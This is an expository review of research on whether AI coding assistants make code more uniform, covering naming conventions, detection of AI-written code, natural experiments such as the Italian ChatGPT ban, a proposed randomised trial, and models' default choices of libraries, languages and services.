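Tamura and Tsugawa made a separate comparison that does have a direction. They searched the commit messages of projects created in September 2025 for the words ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek, then compared projects with at least one match to projects with none.

Projects with a match had longer names for functions, parameters and variables in all six languages. The average Python function name had 16.0 characters in projects with a match and 13.7 in the others. The gap was larger in Rust, where the averages were 16.5 and 12.7. Function and parameter names in projects with a match also contained more words in every language, but the difference was less consistent for variable names.

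Projects with a match also made more use of the style that was already dominant for function names in their language.

| Language | Dominant style | Projects with an AI mention | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% |
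| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |

These levels aren't comparable with Xu and colleagues' 49.8% for Python, because the two teams studied different kinds of projects and classified names differently.

Each language's own naming norm was stronger in projects with an AI mention. Sharpening would produce this pattern, because a model that has learned each language's habits separately would favour snake_case in Python and camelCase in Java. If models were spreading one universal style, Java projects with an AI mention would use more snake_case, or Python projects more camelCase.

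However, part of the pattern may just result from longer names. A one-word name such as `load` has nothing to join, so it counts as neither snake_case nor camelCase. In Python, camelCase made up about 1% of function names in projects with an AI mention and 3% in the others. A switch away from camelCase can therefore explain only about 2 percentage points of the 7-point difference in snake_case shares. Most of the rest probably comes from programmers or models using several words where others used one. The clearest difference across all six languages is thus a preference for longer, more descriptive names, with the words joined in each language's usual way.

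### Collaborators still name things alike

If a few models supplied everyone's conventions, programmers' conventions might no longer depend on whom they work with. To test this, Tamura and Tsugawa built a network of about 9 million GitHub users from public records for 2010 to 2025. They linked two users if both had uploaded code to the same project, leaving out projects with more than 20 such users. If Ben has worked on one project with Ana and another with Chen, Ana and Ben are one step apart, and Ana and Chen are two steps apart.

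Tamura and Tsugawa then compared naming in projects owned by different people. In Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java and Go, naming styles generally became less similar as the distance between owners increased from one step to two and then three. This pattern, which they call network locality, didn't appear consistently in Rust.

In recent projects, naming was still more alike between owners who are close in the network than between those who are far apart, although it became more alike for both. The gaps between near and distant owners seem to have narrowed recently in Python, Java and TypeScript. This could mean that local ties have less influence, or just that all the naming distances fell by the same proportion. For example, if the distances for near and distant owners fell from 1.2 and 1.4 to 0.96 and 1.12, the gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.16, but near owners would still be about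 14% closer.

Network locality doesn't prove that collaborators copy each other's names. They may have chosen to work together because they already had similar habits, or their projects may share code or requirements. The owner of a project may have written little of it. Because the network combines links from all years, two people can count as close in 2016 even if they first worked together in 2024. But the result shows that the recent fall in variety has not erased differences between groups of programmers.

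### What commit messages and late downloads miss

A commit message that contains "ChatGPT" might describe a program feature, such as a button that sends text to ChatGPT, and many people use AI tools without mentioning them. Tamura and Tsugawa's search matched only a small share of new projects in each language, ranging from 0.8% for Java to 6.1% for Rust, with JavaScript at 1.7%.

Other searches suggest that actual use was much higher. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* checked both commits and the files that agents leave behind, and estimates 72% to 76% for projects created after late August 2025. That sample included only projects with at least 100 commits and 10 stars (users'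 bookmarks), so it is weak evidence about the many small projects in Tamura and Tsugawa's data. Even so, their comparison group almost certainly contained many AI users.

The results of a search also depend on which tool people used. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to look for agents in more than 180 million projects. Of the Claude Code commits it identified, about 99% had a recognisable signature in the message. GitHub Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf left practically none. A search of commit messages therefore finds users of tools that sign their commits, but leaves users of tools that rarely do in the comparison group.

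If those hidden users had the same naming habits as the visible ones, the true difference between projects with and without AI help would be larger than the measured one. But the two groups also differ in other ways. Tamura and Tsugawa could use only projects with at least one function, one parameter and one variable. In JavaScript, 80% of the downloaded projects with an AI mention met this condition, compared with 47% of the others. Many projects without a mention may have been very simple, and those that met the condition could still have been simpler on average than the projects with a mention.

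The dates are approximate too. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped projects by when they were created, but for the main comparison they downloaded the code as it stood between July 2025 and January 2026. A project from 2015 could therefore contain names that a person or a model wrote in 2025. Of the pre-2025 projects they checked, 68% had their latest commit in the same quarter they were created. Later changes to the other 32% could make old projects look more like new ones and hide part of the fall in variety. But old projects have also had more time to grow, so some of the apparent change over time may reflect a project's age.

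The comparison based on AI mentions used code downloaded in September 2026, about a year after the projects began. The search for mentions stopped at the start of November 2025, so a project in the comparison group could have had ten months of AI help after that.

### Comments and code structure

Comments, the notes that programmers write in code for human readers, have changed less in quantity than names have in style. Xu and colleagues found no clear trend in the share of comments in Python, C or C++. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of comments stayed roughly stable in 50 long-lived projects. In the median Python project, comments made up 20.6% of lines in 2021, 19.0% in 2024 and 21.2% in 2026. These figures don't show whether the wording of comments has become more alike.

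Marchezan and colleagues also looked at the structure of code and found no general move toward similarity. They studied 25 Java and 25 Python projects that all showed traces of coding agents by 2026. For each project, they compared the functions present in 2021 with those added by 2024 and those added between 2024 and 2026. They used archived copies of the code from each of those years, which avoided the dating problem in Tamura and Tsugawa's study. In Java, the newer functions were significantly less similar to one another in structure than the 2021 functions, while Python showed no significant change.

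This is weaker evidence against homogenisation than it appears, because the comparison paired functions within the same project. Two projects could adopt the same style while the functions inside each stayed as varied as before. The method may also have been biased towards finding a fall in similarity. It searched for each function's closest matches, and the 2021 group had about a million functions to search, compared with about 100,000 in each later group. A larger pool offers more chances of a close match, even if the way people write code hasn't changed.

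*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared code by different people working on the same problem. It used 61,565 programs that contestants published on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. Burtch removed direct copies and near-duplicates, then measured similarity within each contest in two ways. One measure compared counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to rare ones. The other used an embedding designed for code search, which places programs that do similar things close together.

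In a test with 25 artificial programs, the word measure was more sensitive to differences in names, and the embedding was more sensitive to differences in method. Programs that used the same method but different names were 0.75 apart on the word measure and only 0.03 apart on the embedding. Programs that used different methods but the same names were 0.10 apart on the word measure and 0.27 apart on the embedding.

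On the word measure, the average distance between contestants' programs stayed at about 0.78 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then fell by about 0.0017 a month, or roughly 0.07 in total by mid-2026. The embedding measure showed no significant change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a smaller convergence in methods. Variable names and routine steps, such as loading data and drawing charts, were among the parts of the code that converged most. The choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge significantly. Burtch suggests that contestants tell a model which algorithm to use but leave the names and routine steps to its defaults.

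The most striking change was in the random seed, a starting value that machine-learning programmers often set so that others can reproduce a program's random choices. Almost any number will do, but 42 has long been popular because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, about 42% of the Kaggle programs that set a seed used 42. That share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release, and it rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards, reaching 91.9% in May 2026. Burtch found a similar acceleration in machine-learning projects on GitHub, where the share passed 70% in early 2026.

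Contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT's release also wrote programs that became more like their rivals' on the word measure, so newcomers who relied on AI from the start weren't the only source of the convergence in wording. The convergence was strongest among programs that were already conventional, while the most unusual ones stayed about as distinctive as before. Kaggle rewards contestants for finding a better method than everyone else, so methods may stay more varied there than in everyday programming, where people often just need something that works.

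## How can AI influence on code be told apart from coincidence?

Snake_case became more common and naming became less varied while AI tools were spreading, but other changes in programming could have caused the same trends. Each explanation implies different patterns in when names change, which names change and who changes them.

### Other reasons for code to become more alike

Programmers were converging on some conventions before AI models could have influenced them. Yen, Chang and Chan (2022), in *A Computational Analysis of the Dynamics of R Style*, examined 108 million lines of code from packages published between 1998 and 2019 in R, a language used mostly for statistics. From about 2010, snake_case's share of function names grew by almost 20 percentage points, reaching 26.6% in 2019 and making it the most popular style. Yen and colleagues credit style guides, new language features and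 code editors.

If an older trend explains the rise of snake_case in Python, snake_case should have been growing at a similar rate before 2022. It gained about 2 points a year in R, compared with about 3.6 points a year between early 2023 and late 2025 in the Python research code that Xu and colleagues studied. R and Python are different languages, but the comparison shows that ordinary drift can be large.

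Formatters and linters (programs that flag code that breaks style rules) should cause abrupt changes when a project adopts them, and only in the features they control. In the R packages, unusually many lines end at 80 characters, the limit that most style guides and linters recommend. Some linters also check how names are formatted, so they could raise the share of snake_case. But they don't determine whether a programmer writes `item_count` or `num_items`, so they can't easily explain why names would converge on the same wording.

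Changes in who publishes code and what they build can also shift the average naming style. The growing share of computer science projects in Xu and colleagues' sample can't explain the whole rise in snake_case, but the mix of topics within computer science and within other fields may have changed too. Naming differs sharply between communities in R, where snake_case is the most popular style in packages connected with the company RStudio but rare in packages for building windows and buttons with the toolkit Gtk. If such changes explain the trend, it should disappear when researchers follow the same developers doing the same kind of work.

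Copied templates could also explain the convergence. Many projects start from a template, which brings in names that nobody on the project chose. If templates are the cause, the same names should appear together in identical files, and the convergence should shrink once researchers remove the duplicates. Tamura and Tsugawa left out folders with standard names for other people's code, such as `vendor` and `node_modules`, but a template copied into an ordinary folder would still be counted.

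Collaborators may also name things alike because people with similar habits choose to work together, which is called homophily. In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) developed a way to separate homophily from influence and used it to study how a mobile service spread through a messaging network of 27.4 million people. They found that homophily explained more than half of what looked like influence, and that earlier methods had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%.

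If collaborators' code is alike because similar people choose to work together (homophily), the names they use in code should already be alike before their first shared project. That comparison may not be enough to tell homophily from influence. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers generally can't separate homophily, influence and the effects of people's own traits without strong assumptions.

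Similar selection can affect comparisons between AI users and other programmers. People who already liked long, descriptive names may have adopted AI tools sooner. Their projects would then differ from other people's even if the tools had changed nothing.

### How much could model-written code explain?

The composition effect could account for the whole rise in snake_case that Xu and colleagues found. Suppose people's own function names stayed at 40.7% snake_case, while 80% of the names that models wrote were in snake_case. If models wrote a share *s* of all the names, the overall figure would reach 49.8% when:

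40.7 × (1 − s) + 80 × s = 49.8

s = 9.1 / 39.3 = 23%

The 80% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of the model-written names in this sample. Tamura and Tsugawa found almost the same figure, 80.2%, in Python projects that mention AI tools. But those projects contain names written by both people and models, and the figure was 73.2% even in projects that don't mention AI tools. The required share of model-written names depends heavily on the 80% assumption.

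| Snake_case among model-written names | Share of names that models would have to write |
|---|---|
| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 15% |

A share of 23% is realistic. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by the end of 2024 AI wrote between 11.7% (China) and 30.1% (United States) of new or substantially changed Python functions in the six countries studied.

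By the same equation, if models wrote 11.7% of the names, the share of snake_case in people's own names would have had to rise from 40.7% to about 46%. If models wrote 30.1%, it would have had to fall to about 37%. The trend in public code is therefore compatible with people moving toward the models' style, moving away from it or not changing.

The calculation is rough. Some of the names from early 2023 may already have come from models, and a model that revises existing code may keep a person's names. Daniotti and colleagues' estimates also cover Python on GitHub in general, while Xu and colleagues' sample is research code and extends nine months later, when the share of model-written code may have been higher.

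### Tests that separate the explanations

A first test is whether a trend changed when AI tools arrived. Researchers could fit a line to the share of names written in snake_case before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, extend it, and measure how far later code departs from it. They would then repeat the exercise as if the release had come in November 2018 or 2019. If the departures are just as large after these placebo dates, ordinary drift is enough to explain the change. Trott, in *Language models and language change*, describes a similar method for prose, in which researchers extended earlier trends in word use to find words that became unexpectedly common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Timing alone can't rule out other changes that came at the same time, or distinguish people adopting a model's conventions from code the model wrote.

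A shift toward a feature is better evidence of AI influence when only models favour that feature. Snake_case is a poor marker in Python because the main style guide has recommended it since 2001. A better marker is how code builds a list. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, people tended to use a single expression, while models added the items one at a time. If the longer form became more common, neither the style guide nor a formatter would easily explain it, though an influx of beginners might. A shift away from what models favour can also count as evidence against influence, as when variable names in C and C++ grew shorter although models tended to write longer ones.

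Researchers can also check whether the same developer's code changes more as their AI use increases. If an assistant influences naming, a programmer who goes from using it for none of their code to a fifth and then two-fifths should choose names closer to the assistant's style at each step. Comparing developers only with their earlier selves removes any constant differences between them, such as a long-standing taste for descriptive names. Daniotti and colleagues made this comparison for activity but not for naming, and found that going from no AI use to 30% was associated with 2.4% more commits per quarter. A developer who moves to a new job may change tools and habits at once, so this test is strongest when something outside the developer's control changes how much they use AI.

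Features that models don't favour can serve as controls. Suppose a team's variable names move toward a model's style, and its spacing also becomes more regular even though the model's spacing is no more regular than the team's was. A new linter or stricter code review would explain both changes better than the model would. If only the features the model favours change, a general push for tidier code is a less likely explanation. Controls that are equally easy to change are hard to find, since a formatter can fix spacing in a second but can't rename variables sensibly.

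A sharper test compares programmers who switch between models with different habits. Suppose one model usually writes `num_items` and another writes `item_count`. If the models influence how people write code, programmers who switch from the first to the second should use `item_count` more, and those who switch the other way should use it less. An industry-wide trend would not push the two groups in opposite directions. But this test works only for habits the models don't share, and programmers who choose different models may already differ in other ways.

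When people suddenly lose access to a model, it becomes possible to separate code the model supplied from habits they have picked up. The share of snake_case names should drop at once if the model was supplying them, but persist or fade gradually if people have adopted the style. Persistence is evidence that people picked up the style from the model only if their naming changed when they gained access, because people the model never influenced would also carry on as before.

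All of these tests are more convincing with code that people wrote without AI. One source would be a supervised programming exam without internet access, especially one held every year with similar tasks. If the names in students' code moved toward the models' style under those conditions, model-written code could not be the direct cause, though changes in teaching still could be. Unscripted speech, such as in podcasts, offers a similar check for language.

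### What natural experiments have measured

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes some people's access to AI but not other people's. Researchers usually analyse it with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. For example, if snake_case's share fell by 3 percentage points among affected Italian programmers and by 1 point among unaffected French ones, the estimated effect would be a fall of 2 points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

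Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in all, over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. It found no significant overall effect on output, although Italian users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes).

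Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis with two placebo dates, one just before the ban and one before Easter 2022, and didn't find the same pattern.

The ban removed only part of people's access to AI. GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard still worked, and Italians searched much more often for VPN services, which can get around a national block. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also notes that some of the developers may never have used ChatGPT. All of this would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether.

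Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months with 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and that access mainly raised the output of novices, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices did better without it. The two studies used different periods, comparison countries and measures of output, and any of these could explain the conflict. Researchers using the ban to study naming would face similar choices, so a single result would deserve caution.

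Bonabi and colleagues also found that people's use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. This measure is closer to a choice of convention than the amount of code someone writes, but neither study measured style. The code Italian users published is still on GitHub unless they have removed it, so researchers could examine the names used in it.

The effect might be too small to see, though. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 5% of Italian users' function names, the ban removed half of those, and the snake_case shares were the same as in the earlier calculation. Snake_case would then fall by only about 1 percentage point. Four working days would also be a poor test of whether habits fade.

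A newer case began on June 12, 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, but never Fable 5. Fable 5's share of the first group's pull requests (proposed changes to a project) fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and most of the group switched to Opus 4.8. Their pull requests were 1.4 percentage points more likely to be accepted into the project within seven days when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

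Hua did not measure style either, but this switch was much cleaner than the one in Italy. Claude Code can add a line to each commit that identifies the model, so researchers could compare names in code that the same people wrote with Fable 5 and with Opus 4.8. But the two models come from one company and may have similar defaults. The developers also had access to Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension, which is little time to form a habit. The episode could show whether style changes with the model in use, but not whether people keep a model's style after they lose access to it.

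The restricted release of an AI tool can also serve as a natural experiment. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, mainly to employees of GitHub and its owner Microsoft and to the maintainers of popular projects. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) uses this release to study productivity and maintenance work by comparing contributors to Microsoft's projects with others. The release would also suit a study of naming because it came more than a year before ChatGPT, when fewer people in the comparison group had another AI tool. But Microsoft employees may have shared other changes in tools and rules that were unrelated to Copilot.

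### How well can researchers identify AI-written code?

Several of these tests require researchers to know which code a model wrote. The simplest evidence is a programmer's own statement, such as a comment that reads "generated by ChatGPT". Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 111 developers and found that 76.6% always or sometimes declare AI-generated code and the rest never do. Developers were less likely to declare code they had heavily edited.

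Declared code therefore overrepresents unedited model output, which probably makes AI-assisted code look more different from other code than it is. Undeclared model code also gets counted in the comparison group, as it does in searches of commit messages.

Searches for declarations of AI use also pick up false matches. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, ran 480 queries on GitHub and kept 35,361 comments from Python and JavaScript code. While collecting 500 valid examples to check by hand, they discarded 173 false positives, including a comment by a person named Claude.

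Signatures that a tool adds automatically don't depend on the programmer's memory. Hua checked 200 pull requests and found that the model named in the description matched the one named in the commits 96% to 99% of the time. The signatures are therefore good evidence of which Claude model someone used, but not of who wrote each name in the code. Khosravani and Mockus found that many other tools leave no signature, and a developer may rewrite part of an agent's code before saving it.

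Detectors can estimate AI use where nobody declared it. Daniotti and colleagues trained one on Python functions written by people, mostly from 2018, and on AI-written versions of them. One language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Given one AI-written and one human-written function picked at random, the detector has about a 96.4% chance of rating the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written.

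That doesn't mean 96% of its verdicts are right. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 23% of the functions, the detector would flag 24.6% of them, and about one in six of those flags would be wrong. If AI wrote none, the detector would still flag 5%. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the overall share, but they can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong.

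Detectors have a more serious problem as a tool for studying uptake. Daniotti and colleagues' detector analyses the text of code, so it may mistake the work of a person who has started to write like a model for AI output. If researchers remove everything it flags and study the rest, they may exclude the people whose habits changed most. If they use it to measure how much people use AI, a change in someone's own style could register as heavier AI use, creating a correlation between the two even if that person had never used an assistant. Daniotti and colleagues added some human code from 2022 and 2024 to the training data because programming styles change, but this only partly solves the problem. Records of which suggestions a person saw and accepted would be a better measure, because they don't depend on style.

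Experienced readers may be better than software at recognizing AI writing, at least in prose. Trott describes a test with 30 human-written and 30 AI-written articles. Five people who often used language models for writing were right 92.7% of the time on average, while four with little experience averaged 56.7%, close to chance. But nobody could read millions of functions this way, and skilled readers would have the same difficulty with a person who had adopted a model's style.

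### A trial that would separate influence from coincidence

A randomised trial could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would randomly give programmers one of two assistants that differ only in a convention, then compare the code each group later writes without AI. Older trends, homophily and early adopters' tastes should affect both groups equally.

R would be a good language for this trial because no naming style dominates it. In 2019, 26.6% of the function names that Yen and colleagues studied were in snake_case and 21.3% were in camelCase. Each style has a well-known guide that recommends it. These figures predate the spread of AI coding tools, so the researchers running the trial should first check that both styles are still common.

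The trial could have four steps:

1. Every participant writes a short program without AI, which shows their existing habits.
2. Half the participants get an assistant whose hidden instructions tell it to use snake_case. The other half get the same assistant with instructions to use camelCase. Both groups use it for new projects over two months, while the researchers record the suggestions they see and accept.
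3. For the next month, everyone's assistant mixes the two styles equally. Few programmers would agree to give up AI for that long, and this setting would not favour either group.
4. Everyone writes another short program under supervision, without AI, the internet or any existing code to copy.

Participants shouldn't know that the study is about naming until it ends. The tasks should describe things indirectly, as in Lee and colleagues' Copilot experiment, so that the instructions don't suggest names. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* found that experienced developers use slightly longer names than students, so the researchers should balance the study's two groups by experience.

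The main result would be the change in snake_case's share in the first group minus the change in the second. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| What happens | Snake_case group | CamelCase group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep some of the assistant's habit | 50% → 58% | 50% → 48% | 10 points |
| Everyone drifts toward snake_case | 50% → 56% | 50% → 56% | 0 points |
| The influence ends with the assistant | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | 0 points |

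The trial would need to be fairly large, because programmers tend to stick to one style and so differ a lot from each other. If individual shares had a standard deviation of 40 points, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Adjusting for each person's first program could cut that to about 130 if it predicted their later habits well (a correlation of 0.7). *Echoes of AI* (2025), which reports a randomised trial on how maintainable AI-assisted code is, also describes a trial at Google with 96 developers. A naming trial would need to be several times as large, but it could run mostly in the background of people's normal work.

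Colleagues who read each other's code could blur the difference between the groups. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone on a team the same version, though they would then need more participants. They could also test whether the habit spreads through code people read by having a few members of each team work without an assistant but review their colleagues' code. If the names these members chose differed according to their team's version, that would show that the habit can spread this way.

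The trial's result could also help explain the trend in public code. Suppose one assistant always used snake_case and the other never did, and this 100-point difference led to a 10-point difference in the code people later wrote unaided. At the same rate, a model that used snake_case 80% of the time would raise its use by about 4 points among people who started at 40.7%. That is less than half of the 9.1-point rise in research code, even if every programmer had as much exposure as the people in the trial.

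## Do coding assistants narrow the choice of languages and libraries?

Replacing a library, a package of ready-made code that other programs can use, may mean rewriting much of a project, whereas renaming a variable takes seconds. The choice of library also affects people outside the project. Each new user may report bugs, contribute fixes or write tutorials, and each project that uses the library adds examples to the public code that later models train on. A library that assistants never suggest could therefore lose users, contributors and examples in training data.

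A popular library or language may also be the better one, so a model that picks it is not necessarily biased. There is stronger evidence of bias when a model picks the popular option even though another would suit the task better.

### Which tools models choose by default

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model 525 Python tasks and told it to use an external library without saying which. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. That is few compared with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025, but it isn't good evidence that the models narrowed the choice, because the reference solutions to the tasks used only 34.

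A task-by-task comparison with the reference solutions is more informative. NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. This figure probably overstates unnecessary use of NumPy, because it seems to include any task where at least one of the 24 responses used the library, and because a reference solution is only one way to do a task.

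The models also favoured older tools over newer rivals. When Twist and colleagues asked them for a web server's initial code, they used Flask (2010) in 88% of responses and FastAPI (2018) in 9%. The models used pandas, a library for data tables, for 58% of the 525 tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative. Both newer tools were gaining GitHub stars faster than the older ones, which is a sign of interest but doesn't prove they would have suited these tasks better.

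The clearest mismatch between the models' choices and the projects' needs was in programming languages. Twist and colleagues described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, mostly because they need speed (one was a trading platform that has to react quickly). They asked each of eight models for initial code 100 times per project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust, a much faster language.

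When the models were asked to recommend a language, their top choice matched the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. They kept writing Python even though they could name better alternatives. A programmer who asks which language to use may therefore end up with a different one from a programmer who only asks for the code.

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested a full coding agent with newer models. They gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tool, such as "add user authentication", in four newly started projects. Of the responses, 2,073 had an identifiable main choice. In some categories, Claude Code nearly always made the same choice. It picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 94% of the time and Stripe for payments 91%. In others, the choice depended on the project. It always chose Vercel to put the two JavaScript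 websites online and usually chose Railway for the Python project.

Newer models also tended to pick newer tools. The biggest shift was from Prisma (2019) to Drizzle (2022), two tools that connect JavaScript programs to databases. The last column shows the chance that two of a model's picks would be the same.

| Model | Prisma | Drizzle | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 66% |
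| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from one project, with at most 15 responses per model. They suggest that models don't always keep old tools dominant, since the default moved to a newer tool within a few model releases. But the newest model's choices were also the least varied, and every project that relied on its default would have used Drizzle.

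*What Fable Actually Chooses* describes how Amplifying, Ong and Vikati's company, repeated the prompts in June 2026 with two later models. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 21.4% of its picks, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. GitHub Actions and Stripe rose to 100% in their categories, while shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons and menus, fell from 90% to 52%.

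Custom code makes narrowing harder to judge. When an agent writes its own cache (a store of recent results that saves repeated work), neither old nor new caching tools gain a user. This may be temporary, since all 16 of Fable 5's custom caches came with a note naming Redis, an established caching tool, as a later replacement.

These tests have some weaknesses. Amplifying sells similar tests to companies that make programming tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter. In the first study, Claude Code identified the main choice in its own responses. Both studies used new projects, which had little existing code to follow. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that agents use a wider range of libraries in established projects.

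### Different companies' models pull in different directions

Many companies that make models also sell services that programs can use, such as file storage and translation. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models favour their own company's services. They wrote 20 scenarios in which several companies offered a suitable service, and compared ten models from companies with such services, or close ties to them, with three models from companies without them. The measure of bias was:

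bias = model's share of picks for its company − the other three models' share for that company

For example, if a Google model chose Google's services 50% of the time and the three comparison models chose them 35% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points. Subtracting the comparison models' share matters because every model might choose Google's services often.

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias toward their own company when they wrote code in a single response. The largest bias was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias was usually stronger when the models worked as agents and built ten-file projects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose to 39.2 points. Showing the models a list of alternatives didn't reliably reduce the bias.

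An agent's first choice often reappeared later in the same project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of its choices in later files with unrelated jobs were also Google services. Catal and colleagues suggest that an early choice could lock a project into one company's services. But a model that generally favours Google would choose it in both places even if the first choice didn't affect the later ones. Using one company's services throughout a project can also be simpler. The researchers don't claim that any company intended the bias.

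This bias could divide programmers into groups by whose model they use, as could differences in style between companies' models. Agents from different companies also disagree about tools that neither company makes. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same prompts to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The two agents had the same top choice in 7 of 12 categories, but in 6 of those 7 the choice was custom code. Codex recommended Statsig, a service for testing product features, in 27% of responses in Statsig's category, while Claude Code never picked it.

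### Can new tools still break through?

vale.rocks' *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* argues that models hold new tools back. A model learns mostly from material written before its training cut-off, the date when its training data end. In February 2025, for instance, Anthropic's latest models had a cut-off of April 2024. A model therefore gives poor help with a tool released after that date, so fewer people adopt the tool and write about it. Later models then have less material to learn from, which discourages adoption again.

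The essay supports this with a small test from the same month, in which four chatbots each received three requests for a web app that could "do anything". Claude and ChatGPT used React and Tailwind every time. Gemini used neither, and DeepSeek's choices varied. The test shows that two popular chatbots shared a default, but not that the default reduced anyone's use of newer tools.

The essay partly blames system prompts, citing a leaked prompt for one of Claude's features that named React and Tailwind. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong disagrees that hidden prompts are the main cause and points to a mixture of training data, technical limits, the influence of tool vendors, and users' own settings. One of the essay's examples fits Ong's account. When the essay's author asked Claude for an app in another framework, Claude replied that the feature only supported certain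 technologies, including React.

If the argument is right, models should perform better with popular tools. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested this by giving five models one attempt at each of 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for those who already have an advantage to gain more. The table shows how often three of the models succeeded.

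| Language | Qwen3-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 37% | 42% | 80% |
| JavaScript | 39% | 46% | 76% |
| Go | 33% | 39% | 77% |
| Rust | 2% | 24% | 71% |
| Erlang | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Racket | 3% | 2% | 21% |

Gu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's average success rate was 44.8 points higher in five mainstream languages than in Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket. Their rates for the individual languages give a gap of only 28 points, nearly all of it from Erlang and Racket. Go and Rust averaged 74%, compared with 76% for the mainstream five. So, at least with the strongest model, the disadvantage was severe for rare languages but small for newer languages with a large following.

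The test may also exaggerate the problem for someone using an agent. Most of DeepSeek-V3's failed programs in Erlang and Racket wouldn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't turn the code into a working program. An agent can read the compiler's error messages and try again.

Gu and colleagues allowed this kind of correction in a second test. They asked coding tools to build 17 applications, such as a library management system, with six combinations of frameworks, which provide the basic structure of an application. When something failed, the experimenter passed on the error message but gave no other help. The tools usually needed one to three attempts with established combinations such as React and Express. With SolidJS and Actix, two newer frameworks, they often needed more than five attempts or never finished. Error messages alone didn't remove the disadvantage, though some of the newer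 combinations may also be harder to use for reasons unrelated to training data.

In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026) argues that the disadvantage has largely disappeared for programmers who choose their own tools. Willison had the same worry about older models, but found that new agents work well with tools too recent to be in their training data. Willison starts by telling the agent to read a tool's built-in instructions. In a project that already uses an unfamiliar library, the agent can study the existing code, copy its patterns and test the result. Gu and colleagues gave the assistants neither documentation nor example code, so their results don't contradict Willison's.

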